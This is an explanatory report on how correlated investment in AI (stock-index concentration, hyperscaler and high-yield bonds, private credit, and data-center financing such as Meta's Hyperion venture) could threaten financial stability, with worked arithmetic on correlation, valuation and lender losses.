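# Correlated financial exposure to AI and the risk to financial stability

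## What makes a financial exposure to AI a risk to the whole system?

Financial exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is correlated when many investors and lenders hold shares, bonds and loans whose value depends on the same expectations about AI. An exposure is any holding or promise that can lead to a loss. For example, a saver who owns shares in a chip maker and a pension fund that has lent money for a data center, a building full of computers that run AI models, could both lose money if businesses buy less AI than forecast. By 2026 such exposures had spread from the stock market into corporate bonds, bank lending and private loan funds, and central banks were studying whether a fall in the prices of AI-related assets could damage the wider economy.

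Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one part of finance disrupt credit, payments or markets widely enough to harm the economy. For instance, a bakery with no connection to AI might be unable to renew its loan because its bank has lost too much elsewhere. Large losses do not always do this kind of damage. If investors lose their own money and can bear the loss, the harm mostly stops with them. Macroprudential policy is regulation that aims to keep the whole financial system stable, while microprudential regulation aims to keep individual firms sound.

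*Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016) sets out what the macroprudential regulator should watch. It was published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It separates the build-up of risk over time from the way links between firms distribute risk at any one moment, and it lists common exposures among those links. Common exposures are holdings or loans whose value depends on the same cause, so they lose value together.

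The case for singling out common exposures goes back to *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003), an essay by a BIS economist. It compares the financial system to an investor's portfolio in which each security is a bank or other financial firm. A microprudential supervisor inspects the securities one by one, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about the loss on the whole portfolio, which depends heavily on whether the securities fall together. Borio argued that the failures of single firms, such as the British bank Barings, had done far less economic harm than crises in which many institutions had lent against the same boom, as in Japan and the Nordic countries around 1990. He based this on a reading of two decades of crises, not a statistical test, and conceded that economists still understood such crises poorly. If he was right,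 trouble over AI could begin without the collapse of any one company.

### How losses spread

Losses can spread most simply through direct loans between firms. If a hedge fund cannot repay its bank, the bank takes the loss, and if the bank is weak, its own creditors may lose money too.

Common holdings can expose institutions to the same loss even if they have no contract with each other. Two insurers may both own bonds of the same data-center operator, for example, and a default would hurt both on the same day. Supervisors have a harder time seeing this overlap than a loan, which appears in a bank's books, because they have to compare portfolios to find it. The FSB's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) calls such overlaps indirect exposures and describes them as harder to identify and measure than direct ones.

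Forced selling adds new losses to the original ones, and it usually starts with leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital would buy. A fund that puts up $25 and borrows $75 loses 40% of its capital when its assets fall by 10%. Its lender may then make a margin call, a demand for more collateral or repayment. A fund without spare cash has to sell. Its sales push prices down further, which brings margin calls for other funds and losses for holders who never borrowed at all. As the FSB noted, leverage also lets firms hedge, and a borrower who can still borrow more can steady a market by buying when others are selling. The danger comes when many borrowers reach their limits at the same time.

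Much of this borrowing and lending now happens outside banks. A nonbank is a financial firm that lends or invests without being a bank, such as a hedge fund, insurer, pension fund or private credit fund. According to the FSB (2025), nonbanks held $256.8 trillion in 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets, and their assets grew twice as fast as those of banks that year. That total includes many institutions that few people would call dangerous. The FSB estimated that $76.3 trillion of it belongs to entities whose lending activities may pose bank-like risks. It also reported severe gaps in the data on private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies and do not trade on public markets. Private credit is one of the fastest-growing sources of money for AI, so these gaps make financial exposure to AI harder to measure.

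### The arithmetic of correlation

Spreading money over many investments normally reduces risk, because some do well while others do badly. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation between the investments. Correlation ranges from 1 for two investments that always move together to −1 for two that always move in opposite directions, and it is 0 when their movements have no linear relation.

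Take a portfolio of n exposures of equal size. Let each have a standard deviation of s (the usual measure of how widely its returns swing around their average) and let every pair have correlation r. The portfolio's return is the average of the n returns. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, adds up n terms of s² for the exposures themselves and n(n − 1) terms of r·s² for the pairs, and divides the sum by n²:

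variance = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

With 20 exposures and a standard deviation of 10% each, r = 0 gives a portfolio variance of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and a standard deviation of about 2.2%. At r = 0.5, the variance is 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.475) = 0.00525 and the standard deviation is about 7.2%, more than three times as high, even though the risk of each exposure is unchanged.

Adding more holdings barely reduces the risk. The first term in the brackets shrinks as n grows, but the second approaches r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand exposures leave a standard deviation of 7.1%. At that correlation, 20 exposures diversify risk about as well as two uncorrelated ones. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, called this equivalent number of uncorrelated holdings the "effective portfolio size" and found that in most cases it is much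 smaller than the number of assets held.

A wrong guess about r distorts estimates of rare losses most. Suppose a lender assumes that r = 0 and that returns follow a normal distribution. A loss of 6.7% below the average then looks like a three-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about 1 in 740. If r is really 0.5, the probability is about 1 in 6. Real markets can be worse, because a single correlation figure describes ordinary days better than extreme ones. Borio cautioned that what counts for a regulator is how closely losses coincide in the worst cases.

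Firms mostly estimate r from past prices, and most of the past was calm. Ang and Chen found in 2002 that correlations between US shares are much higher in falling markets, especially in extreme falls, according to the literature review in *Longitudinal market structure detection using a dynamic modularity-spectral algorithm* (2024). *When market boundaries weaken* (2026) reports similar findings for links between different kinds of asset, and warns that an average over a whole sample can understate how closely markets move together in turbulent periods. Medo and colleagues likewise found that their measure of effective portfolio size shrank further in financial crises.

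Forced selling partly explains why assets with little in common can fall together. A fund that faces a margin call on its chip shares may sell government bonds to raise the cash, so both assets fall because the same funds own them. Past prices also don't reflect links between assets that formed later. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, made this point about AI in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), arguing that financial firms may have to revise their assumptions about correlations under stress as technology companies and electricity utilities become more dependent on each other.

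Booms also mislead because, as Borio observed, the usual indicators of risk tend to look most reassuring near the peak, when asset prices are high and credit spreads (the extra interest a borrower pays over the rate on a safe government bond) are narrow. The Bank of England estimated that corporate credit spreads in June 2026 were in the lower half of their historical range. Investors cannot tell from the spread alone whether borrowers are sound or a boom is in its late stage.

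### The AI supply chain and the turn to outside money in 2025

The companies whose finances are linked form a chain. Chip makers such as Nvidia design or manufacture the processors. Hyperscalers, the largest data-center operators, buy most of them. The usual list of hyperscalers is Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and the Bank of England added SpaceX in its November 2026 count. Smaller data-center operators build and rent out more capacity. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly develop frontier AI models, rent computing power from both kinds of operator. Some business software companies build on the labs' models, while others compete with them.

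Chip makers earn revenue from hyperscalers' spending, and the labs earn theirs using the data centers that hyperscalers build. The Bank of England concluded in July that this dependence on five companies' investment decisions, together with fragile financing, makes it more likely that one bad shock would lower profit expectations across many AI businesses at once. In the formula, r between these businesses is high, so an investor who owns ten companies along the chain holds far fewer than ten separate bets.

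Until recently, the chain's biggest spenders paid for their own expansion. *Financing the AI boom*, by the BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), showed that the five hyperscalers had long carried much less debt than other US companies because their existing businesses produced enough cash to cover investment. By the time the paper was written, these companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived things such as buildings and machines) exceeded their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure). Capital expenditure was therefore absorbing more than half of their cash from operations.

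According to the Bank of England, the investment that AI-focused companies needed outgrew their internal cash flow in 2025. In its December *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank still expected hyperscalers to pay for much of the construction from their operations. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed externally, mostly through debt.

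Analysts' average forecast of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2028 rose from below $600 billion in December 2025 to above $1 trillion by the following July. Some of the new money came from shareholders. Alphabet alone raised just under $85 billion by issuing shares in the second quarter of 2026. The Bank of England estimated in November that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

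If the plans fail, who bears the losses depends on how they were funded. When a company invests its own cash and the project disappoints, its shareholders become poorer but nobody defaults. Debt requires fixed payments, and a borrower who misses them passes the loss to a lender who may have borrowed too. For this reason, the Bank of England regarded the share issues as potentially good for stability.

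Assessments of the danger shifted during 2026. In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks moderate, partly because AI investment, at around 1% of US output, was about half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress was increasingly likely to spread from one area to another. It had seen only limited spillovers up to then, despite repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn.

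### Four exposures, and what would hurt each

Share indices are the most familiar of the four exposures covered in the following sections. An index such as the S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so anyone who owns a fund that tracks the index is also invested in AI companies. According to the Bank of England, these companies made up about half of the index in June 2026. Shareholders lose money if AI earns less than investors expect, which could happen if businesses adopt it slowly, if it costs too much to run, or if shortages of chips and electricity delay construction.

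Data-center finance covers the bonds, private loans and leases that pay for the buildings and the machines inside them. Weak demand for AI would hurt lenders as well as shareholders. Rapid progress could also hurt lenders, because much of the debt runs for more than ten years and a data center that cannot house the newest chips may lose its tenants before the debt comes due.

Some of the risk in private loans to software companies comes from AI succeeding rather than failing, because lenders lose money if AI works so well that customers stop paying for conventional software. Early in 2026, new AI models led investors to doubt the future of some software businesses, and the Bank of England took the episode as evidence that advances in AI can cause losses in other industries.

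A fund that owns both an index tracker and software loans has an unreliable hedge. Good news about AI may raise the value of the tracker and lower that of the loans, but some shocks would hurt both. If AI turned out to be both capable and cheap, competition would keep profits low for the companies that built the data centers, while software companies would still lose customers. A general retreat from risky assets would also hurt both shares and loans, whatever set it off. The correlation between the two exposures therefore depends on the kind of shock, and a single estimate from past data will miss this.

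The risk of lending to hedge funds and other borrowers against AI shares depends more on how fast the shares fall than on why. A disappointing profit report, a rise in interest rates or a false rumor can all trigger margin calls. Even if the price recovers within a month, a borrower who had to sell in the meantime has already taken the loss.

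## How much of the stock market now depends on AI companies?

According to the Bank of England, AI companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, rose from about a quarter at the end of 2022 to about half in June 2026. The index accounts for around half the value of all the world's listed shares, so the AI companies in it made up roughly a quarter of that value, not counting AI companies listed elsewhere.

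### What counts as an AI company

The Bank calculated its figure by taking a list of companies from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds, adding up their market values and dividing the total by the value of the whole index. It did the same for the main indices of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the UK. Concentration was highest in the United States and East Asia, where the largest businesses in the AI supply chain, such as Nvidia, Alphabet and Samsung, are listed. UK indices were much less exposed, but this gives British savers limited protection because a fund that tracks the world market puts about half its money into S&P 500 companies.

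The method counts a company's whole value even if AI explains only part of it. Microsoft sells office software and Amazon runs an online shop, and both would be worth a great deal without AI. The method may also miss companies that AI affects indirectly. According to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), AI news can move the share prices of electricity suppliers and commodity producers. The comparison over time has a smaller flaw, because the Bank used the June 2026 members of each index for every date. Its 2022 figure therefore leaves out companies that have since dropped out and includes some that had not yet joined. This probably changes little, because the largest AI companies belonged to the S&P 500 throughout.

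Other common figures count fewer companies. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025, the IMF named the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and judged that the concentration of market value in a handful of firms was at a historical high. The asset manager Ethenea put the seven at around 34% of the S&P 500 in May 2026, in a comment published by Financial Investigator as *Ethenea* (2026). Another measure covers the five largest companies, whatever their business. They made up nearly 30% of the index in October 2025, the most in half a century, according to Bank of England figures reported by AGCC, a Scottish chamber of commerce.

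The gap between a third and a half arises mostly because the Bank's list includes more companies. The seven include Apple and Tesla, which mainly sell phones and cars, but exclude Oracle, a hyperscaler, and every chip maker except Nvidia. Chip makers' shares rose especially fast in 2026. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, gained 97% between January and late June. Even if all seven are on the Bank's list, other companies must account for about 16 percentage points of its 50% share.

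The five largest companies are a useful guide to the risk that one giant company does badly, but the Bank's longer list is better for judging correlated losses, because shares in a chip maker and in the hyperscaler that buys its chips can fall on the same news.

### What a fall in AI shares takes off the index

The effect on an index follows from the weights. If AI shares have weight w and change by a, while all other shares change by b, then

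change in index = w·a + (1 − w)·b

If AI shares fall by 40% and all others stay flat, an index with half its weight in AI shares loses 20%. In 2022, when their weight was a quarter, the same fall would have cut the index by 10%, and AI shares would have had to fall by 80% to cause a 20% loss.

| Which companies | Source and date | Share of S&P 500 | Index loss if they fall 40% and others stay flat |
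|---|---|---|---|
| Companies held by AI funds | Bank of England, end of 2022 | about 25% | 10% |
| Companies held by AI funds | Bank of England, June 2026 | about 50% | 20% |
| Magnificent Seven | Financial Investigator, May 2026 | about 34% | 14% |
| Five largest companies | AGCC, October 2025 | nearly 30% | 12% |

Assuming that other shares would hold their value is optimistic. If AI companies made up half of the S&P 500 and fell by 40% while the other shares fell by 10%, the index would lose 25%. A 40% fall in the S&P 500's AI companies alone would wipe out about a tenth of the value of all listed shares worldwide.

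### How index funds pass the concentration on

An index fund follows the market's weights as prices change. A saver who put $10,000 into an S&P 500 fund when AI companies made up a quarter of the index would have $2,500 in AI shares and $7,500 in everything else. If AI shares then tripled while the others stayed flat, the saver would have $7,500 in each. Half of the savings would then depend on AI companies without the saver making another trade, and half of any new contribution would also go into AI shares.

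Euro area investors doubled their holdings of all shares over a decade but quadrupled their holdings of US shares, according to *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank. Rising valuations explain about 70% of the increase in US holdings between 2015 and 2025, and net purchases explain the rest. Households own a growing part of these shares indirectly, through defined contribution pensions and unit-linked insurance, whose payouts depend on how the underlying investments perform.

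Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), in *The AI boom*, estimated that euro area households have around €440 billion of exposure to US technology shares, and noted that people may not know how concentrated their investments are. Insurers and pension funds also hold significant amounts.

It is less clear whether index funds make a fall worse. When a share's price drops, an index fund does not need to sell it, because the share's weight in the index drops too. But when savers withdraw money, the fund has to sell some of everything it holds. If savers took out $100 after bad news about AI, a fund with half of its assets in AI companies would sell $50 of shares in banks, food makers and other businesses that the news did not concern. Index funds can therefore spread a loss of confidence in AI to the rest of the market, but only if savers withdraw money.

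Baudino and colleagues modeled weekly flows into and out of euro area funds from January 2007 to May 2026, which provides some evidence on how quickly savers might leave. Flows into funds for US technology shares reacted more strongly to news about interest rates, the economy and risk than flows into broader share funds did. The model assumed that good news brings money in, so only the difference in the size of the reaction is a finding. Baudino and colleagues also noted that funds keep limited cash, so large withdrawals could force them to sell assets.

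### What the new listings change

Until 2026, ordinary savers had few ways to invest directly in the AI labs, because the labs' shares did not trade on a stock exchange. In June 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, raised $75 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, up to that time. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Bank of England expected OpenAI to list as well.

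Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Index savers come to own a newly listed company only when an index provider admits it. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported that experts expected Anthropic to reach Americans through index funds and 401(k) plans, which are employer-sponsored retirement accounts. Ethenea estimated in May that adding SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to the Magnificent Seven could lift the group from 34% to around 40% of the S&P 500. That estimate implies the three newcomers are worth about a tenth of the existing index. Adding the same amount to the Bank's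 longer list would raise AI companies' share from 50% to about 55%.

The initial effect would be much smaller, because the S&P 500 counts only the shares that outside investors can trade. The figures for Anthropic's offering imply that it sold only about 5% of the company. At the first day's closing price, those shares were worth around $95 billion and the whole company more than $1.7 trillion. Anthropic's weight in the index would grow as founders, staff and early investors sold their shares.

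Index providers have also shortened the time new companies must wait to join an index. Investment Officer, a trade publication, reported critics' fears that rule changes by Nasdaq, the US exchange and index provider, could force index funds to buy highly valued companies with few tradable shares soon after they list. Two portfolio managers at Aegon, Jacob Vijverberg and Jordy Hermanns, told Investment Officer in May that such funds would probably be exposed to the volatility of the first weeks of trading. Index funds must buy whatever the price, which benefits existing shareholders. Ethenea, which estimated that these funds account for 25% to 30% of daily trading in the S&P 500, expected compulsory purchases in the tens of billions of dollars. Aegon and Ethenea both manage money and have an interest in criticising passive funds, but the forced buying follows from the index rules.

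### Measuring whether shares are expensive

High concentration would matter less if the companies' profits justified their prices. The simplest check is the price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's profit per share. In early October 2025, the median AI share cost 31 times the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next 12 months, against 19 times for the S&P 500, according to *All chips in!*. For the typical AI company to reach the lower ratio without its share price lagging the market, its profits would have to grow faster than the market's by about 10% a year for five years, or about 5% a year for ten.

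Profits rise in booms and fall in recessions, so a single year's profits can mislead. The economist Robert Shiller therefore developed the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides the share price by the average of the past ten years' profits, adjusted for inflation. Andersson and colleagues found that in August 2026 the ratio for US shares was close to its historical peak. The Bank of England had already compared valuations on this measure with the peak of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000, by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

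A high CAPE might be reasonable if safe investments paid almost nothing. The excess CAPE yield allows for this:

excess CAPE yield = 1/CAPE − real interest rate on long-term government bonds

At a CAPE of 40, for example, shares have an earnings yield of 2.5%. If government bonds pay 2% after inflation, shares have an excess yield of only 0.5% to reward investors for the risk of owning them. At a CAPE of 20, the excess yield would be 3%. A low excess yield therefore means shares are expensive. In June 2026, the excess yield for the S&P 500 was falling toward levels last seen in the dot-com bubble.

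The Bank of England then took out the 30 S&P 500 companies that AI affects most, using a list from JP Morgan. The excess yield on the remaining companies was still around its lowest since 2007, the year before the global financial crisis. Optimism about AI is therefore only part of the reason US shares are expensive. The flat prices assumed in the arithmetic above are also less likely, because the other companies' high valuations could fall too.

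CAPE makes fast-growing companies look more expensive because their average profits over the past ten years understate their current earning power. For example, two companies' shares might both cost 25 times their current profits. If one company has raised its profits by 3% a year for ten years and the other by 15%, their CAPEs are about 28 and 43. To remove this bias, the Bank also calculated the excess yield using the profits that analysts expected three years ahead. That yield was also close to historical lows, though the result depends on the analysts' forecasts being right.

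### The bubble debate

Defenders of the prices can point to profits that companies have already earned. According to Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs*, the ECB did not believe a bubble had formed, because today's AI companies are highly profitable, carry little debt and have other businesses, while unprofitable start-ups drove the dot-com boom. Hyperscalers have since borrowed more, which weakens the argument about debt. The argument about profits held up in the first half of 2026, when good results led analysts to raise their forecasts and share prices rose partly because of higher earnings. Forecasts of AI investment have also repeatedly been too low.

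Higher investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because one company's spending adds to another's profit. If a hyperscaler buys $100 of chips, the chip maker records the sale at once, while the hyperscaler may spread the cost over five years and charge only $20 against its first year's profits. Their combined profits rise during construction, whether or not anyone ends up paying for the computing power. If the hyperscaler then stopped buying, the chip maker's sales would fall immediately, and the hyperscaler would still have $80 of costs to record. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes underlying demand hard to gauge, and that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

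Those expectations reach far ahead. A standard formula for the value of a share that pays a steadily growing dividend is

value = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 8%, a share that pays a $1 dividend next year is worth $25 if the dividend grows by 4% a year forever and $50 if it grows by 6%. At 6% growth, 83% of the share's value comes from dividends more than ten years away, compared with 56% at 2% growth. Small changes in beliefs about the 2030s and 2040s can therefore change the price of a fast-growing company a lot.

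Shortages, high running costs and slow adoption threaten these long-range forecasts. The Bank of England said that much of the chip supply chain is in East Asia, and that cost may be a particular obstacle for complicated tasks because long chains of reasoning use a lot of computing power. Lenders may also lose patience before revenue arrives. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said on 9 November that investors may be pricing in gains that come late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He also said AI investment had helped keep UK economic activity stronger than expected.

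Andersson and colleagues argued that a correction is likely even if today's prices are rational. They drew on a 2009 model by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, in which uncertainty about a new technology makes its shares more expensive. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the dividend formula values a share at $16.67 in one case and $50 in the other. The average, about $33, is well above the $25 the share would be worth if growth were certain to be 4%. While the technology is small, investors can diversify away the risk that it fails. Once the whole economy relies on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return. If the required return rises from 8% to 9%, a share with 6% growth falls from $50 to about $33, even without bad news about its profits.

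The same authors also considered a second explanation, that overconfident investors push prices above what profits can support and then lose their nerve. Under either explanation, prices eventually fall. They accepted that nobody can predict when, that strong enough profit growth can offset the higher required return, and that prices after a correction could still be above today's. Their precedents include railways, electricity and the internet, all of which economists study partly because they ended in busts. The argument is a good reason for banks and regulators to prepare for a fall, but it would be hard to prove wrong and doesn't help investors much in deciding when to sell. The IMF's models already showed prices well above fundamentals in October 2025, and the S&P 500 then gained around 10% between the Bank of England's December and July reports.

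### Does concentration predict crashes?

Economists have not established that a concentrated market is more likely to crash. Andersson and colleagues based their expectation of a correction on research into new technologies and investor psychology, and cited no study in which high concentration predicted a crash. The dot-com crash gives little support to the idea, since the ECB found in January 2025 that US market value was more concentrated than it had been during that bubble. Concentration then increased further over the next year and a half while prices rose. Two episodes can't settle the question, but they suggest that concentration is a poor signal of when a crash will come.

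The Bank of England said that high and growing market concentration increases the potential impact if investors revalue AI companies. A given percentage fall in a company's share price lowers an index more when the company makes up more of that index, so this claim does not depend on a forecast of when prices will fall.

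## Who lends for data centers, and who loses if they earn too little?

Lenders are promised repayment, unlike savers who own AI companies through an index fund. If a data center earns too little, its owners therefore normally lose their money before its lenders do. The lenders' safety depends on how much the owners put in, what property the lenders can seize and whether a stronger company has guaranteed the debt. By 2026 companies were paying for data centers with many kinds of debt, and these protections varied widely from one kind to another.

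### A $10 billion example

Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion, using $2 billion of its own money and borrowing $8 billion at 7%. Interest comes to $560 million a year. A single tenant pays $960 million in rent, after running costs. Lenders compare the two with a ratio:

interest coverage = rent / interest

Rent covers the interest 1.7 times. If rent halves to $480 million a year, it covers only 86% of the interest, and the owner has to find the other $80 million elsewhere or default.

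Rent can fall less before the company runs short if it also has to repay the $8 billion. Equal yearly payments over 20 years would come to about $755 million, and a 21% fall in rent would cause a shortfall, compared with 42% when only interest is due. A company can postpone repayment by planning to refinance, which means taking out a new loan to repay the old one when it falls due. But if lenders by then wanted 9%, interest alone would cost $720 million a year.

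Now suppose the tenant leaves and the site sells for $4 billion. Another company, often the tenant itself, has guaranteed that the site will be worth at least $7 billion, so that company pays the missing $3 billion. The lenders receive $7 billion of the $8 billion they are owed and lose $1 billion, and the owner loses its whole $2 billion investment. Without the guarantee, the lenders would have lost $4 billion.

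| Site sells for | Owner loses | Lenders lose | Guarantor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $1 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $7.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | nothing |
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| nothing | $2 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |

The guarantee protects lenders better against a collapse than against a moderate shortfall, because they bear the gap between the $8 billion debt and the $7 billion floor before the guarantor pays anything. It also works only if the guarantor can pay, and an AI correction that empties the building might weaken the guarantor too.

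### Hyperscaler bonds

The buyers of hyperscalers' ordinary bonds, mainly asset managers, insurers and pension funds, lend to the whole company and rely on all of its income, not on that of a particular data center. Meta, for example, earned $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from advertising. If one of its data centers failed, shareholders would absorb the loss, and bondholders would go unpaid only if the whole company could no longer cover its debts.

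The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue $305 billion of bonds in 2026. According to Morningstar, that equals about 8% of the year's investment-grade corporate issues, which come from borrowers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Hyperscalers, chip makers and data-center operators together were borrowing more than the UK government.

These bonds are changing what a typical bond investor owns. The Bank of England reported in July that the five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of new issues in 2026 up to early May. JP Morgan expected technology companies to overtake banks as the largest sector in that market by the end of the year. Bond index funds typically weight companies by how much debt they have outstanding, so a saver who holds both a share fund and a bond fund may be exposed to the same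 few companies through both.

Most hyperscalers have credit ratings of AA− or higher, and the market had absorbed their bonds easily up to July. Bondholders can still lose money without a default. At the end of March 2026, Meta's bonds had a market value of $55.9 billion, about 5% less than the $58.75 billion recorded in Meta's accounts. Investors who hold the bonds until they mature will be repaid in full, but a fund that has to sell early to pay savers who withdraw their money takes the loss.

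### High-yield bonds

Companies with weaker finances sell high-yield bonds, which rating agencies place below investment grade. The usual buyers are specialist bond funds, insurers and hedge funds, and they often accept a higher interest rate instead of collateral. AI companies made up 1% of JP Morgan's high-yield index at the end of 2025. According to the Bank of England, they accounted for 41% of the US high-yield bonds that companies sold in the first half of 2026 to raise new money rather than replace old debt.

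One of these borrowers is CoreWeave, a "neocloud", or company that buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. Its total debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bonds it sold in June at a yield of about 9.7% yielded around 15% by mid-October. The average yield on speculative-grade bonds was 8.41%, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

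The yields rose further in November. CoreWeave's notes due in 2031 traded near 74 cents on the dollar on November 25 and yielded 17.9%, according to *CoreWeave*, an analysis of the company's loan contracts by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). If government bonds yielded about 5%, investors were demanding roughly 13 percentage points extra. If they expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, and so lose 60, the extra yield would compensate them for a default risk of about 22% a year (13/0.6). The true risk is probably lower, because investors also demand extra yield for uncertainty and for bonds that are hard to sell.

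Bad news about other companies can lower the price of these bonds. On October 20, CoreWeave's notes fell to new lows after Elice Group, a South Korean company with a similar business, lost 32% on its first day of trading, according to *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026). Elice's listing had no direct effect on CoreWeave's customers or debts, but investors treated it as evidence about the business model the two companies share, so both companies' securities fell.

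High yields hurt most when a company needs new money to keep building. George Schultze, an investor in distressed debt, told Burns that CoreWeave would need to raise money from shareholders because bond buyers don't like to fund business plans forever. CoreWeave had already sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes in September at 2.875% interest. Holders accept the low rate because they can exchange the notes for shares and profit if the share price rises. If it doesn't, they hold unsecured debt that pays little interest.

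A strong tenant doesn't guarantee that a data center developer can borrow cheaply. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data center for Meta, had to offer bond investors large concessions in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

### Private credit and pooled loans

Private credit funds get their money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. A fund can negotiate its own collateral and conditions with each borrower, but the loans have no market price that would show outsiders when one has gone bad.

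The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put what the Bank of England called the "share of private credit financing AI investment" at 9% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. This phrase could mean private lenders' share of AI finance or AI's share of private lending. Either way, the share almost quadrupled in a year.

SpaceX's chip lease shows what a private lender can negotiate. SpaceX rents the chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. Each quarter it pays one-twentieth of the financed cost plus interest, so it will have paid for the chips after five years. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SpaceX reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. The lender therefore depends mainly on SpaceX staying solvent, and much less on the chips' resale value.

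By November some private credit funds had become pickier about AI deals because of worries about credit quality, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). When a private loan fails, the borrower's owners lose first and the fund's investors next. A bank that has lent to the fund may also be at risk.

Companies can also sell asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of rents or similar income, and commercial mortgage-backed securities, which pay them from a pool of mortgages on business property. Morgan Stanley expected both to help fund data centers between 2026 and 2028. Investors usually buy slices, called tranches, and losses wipe out the lowest slice before they reach the next.

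The safety of the top slice depends heavily on how likely the loans are to fail together. Suppose a pool holds ten equal loans, each with a 10% chance of failing and losing half its value. The bottom slice absorbs the first 10% of losses and the middle slice the next 20%, so the top slice loses money only if at least seven loans fail. If the loans fail independently, the chance of this is about 1 in 110,000. If all ten depend on the same tenant and fail together, it is 1 in 10. Real pools fall somewhere in between, so buyers have to judge whether data centers with different names and addresses depend on the same tenants for rent.

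### Meta's Louisiana campus, step by step

A special purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns an asset and borrows against it, often so that the debt stays off its sponsor's balance sheet. Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private lending and property, used one to build the Hyperion data center campus in Louisiana.

In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with Blue Owl to develop its Hyperion data center campus (Meta, 2025). Meta contributed land and partly finished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and took 80% of the venture, while Meta kept 20% and received a one-time payment of about $3 billion. The partners promised to cover development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes. Those costs included buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. Meta has since raised its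 planned investment in the campus to more than $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*).

Blue Owl's side then borrowed most of its share. A holding company named Beignet Investor sold $27 billion of bonds, and Blue Owl's funds put in only about $3 billion of their own money, according to 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The initial $7 billion therefore probably included borrowed money. The bonds raised more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the development costs, perhaps because interest is due for years before any rent arrives. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, bought some of the bonds.

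Meta will rent the campus from 2029 on four-year leases, which it can renew for up to 20 years in total. Hyperscale leases typically run longer, for at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site. Meta has promised to pay about $12.3 billion over the initial leases, which is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, even before interest. To be repaid in full, the bondholders need Meta to renew, another tenant to replace it or someone else to cover the gap.

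Meta covered the gap with a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If it ends or declines to renew a lease and certain other conditions apply, it must pay any shortfall between the property's market value and an agreed threshold. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total and decrease over time. If Meta left when the threshold was $25 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion, it would owe the venture $10 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

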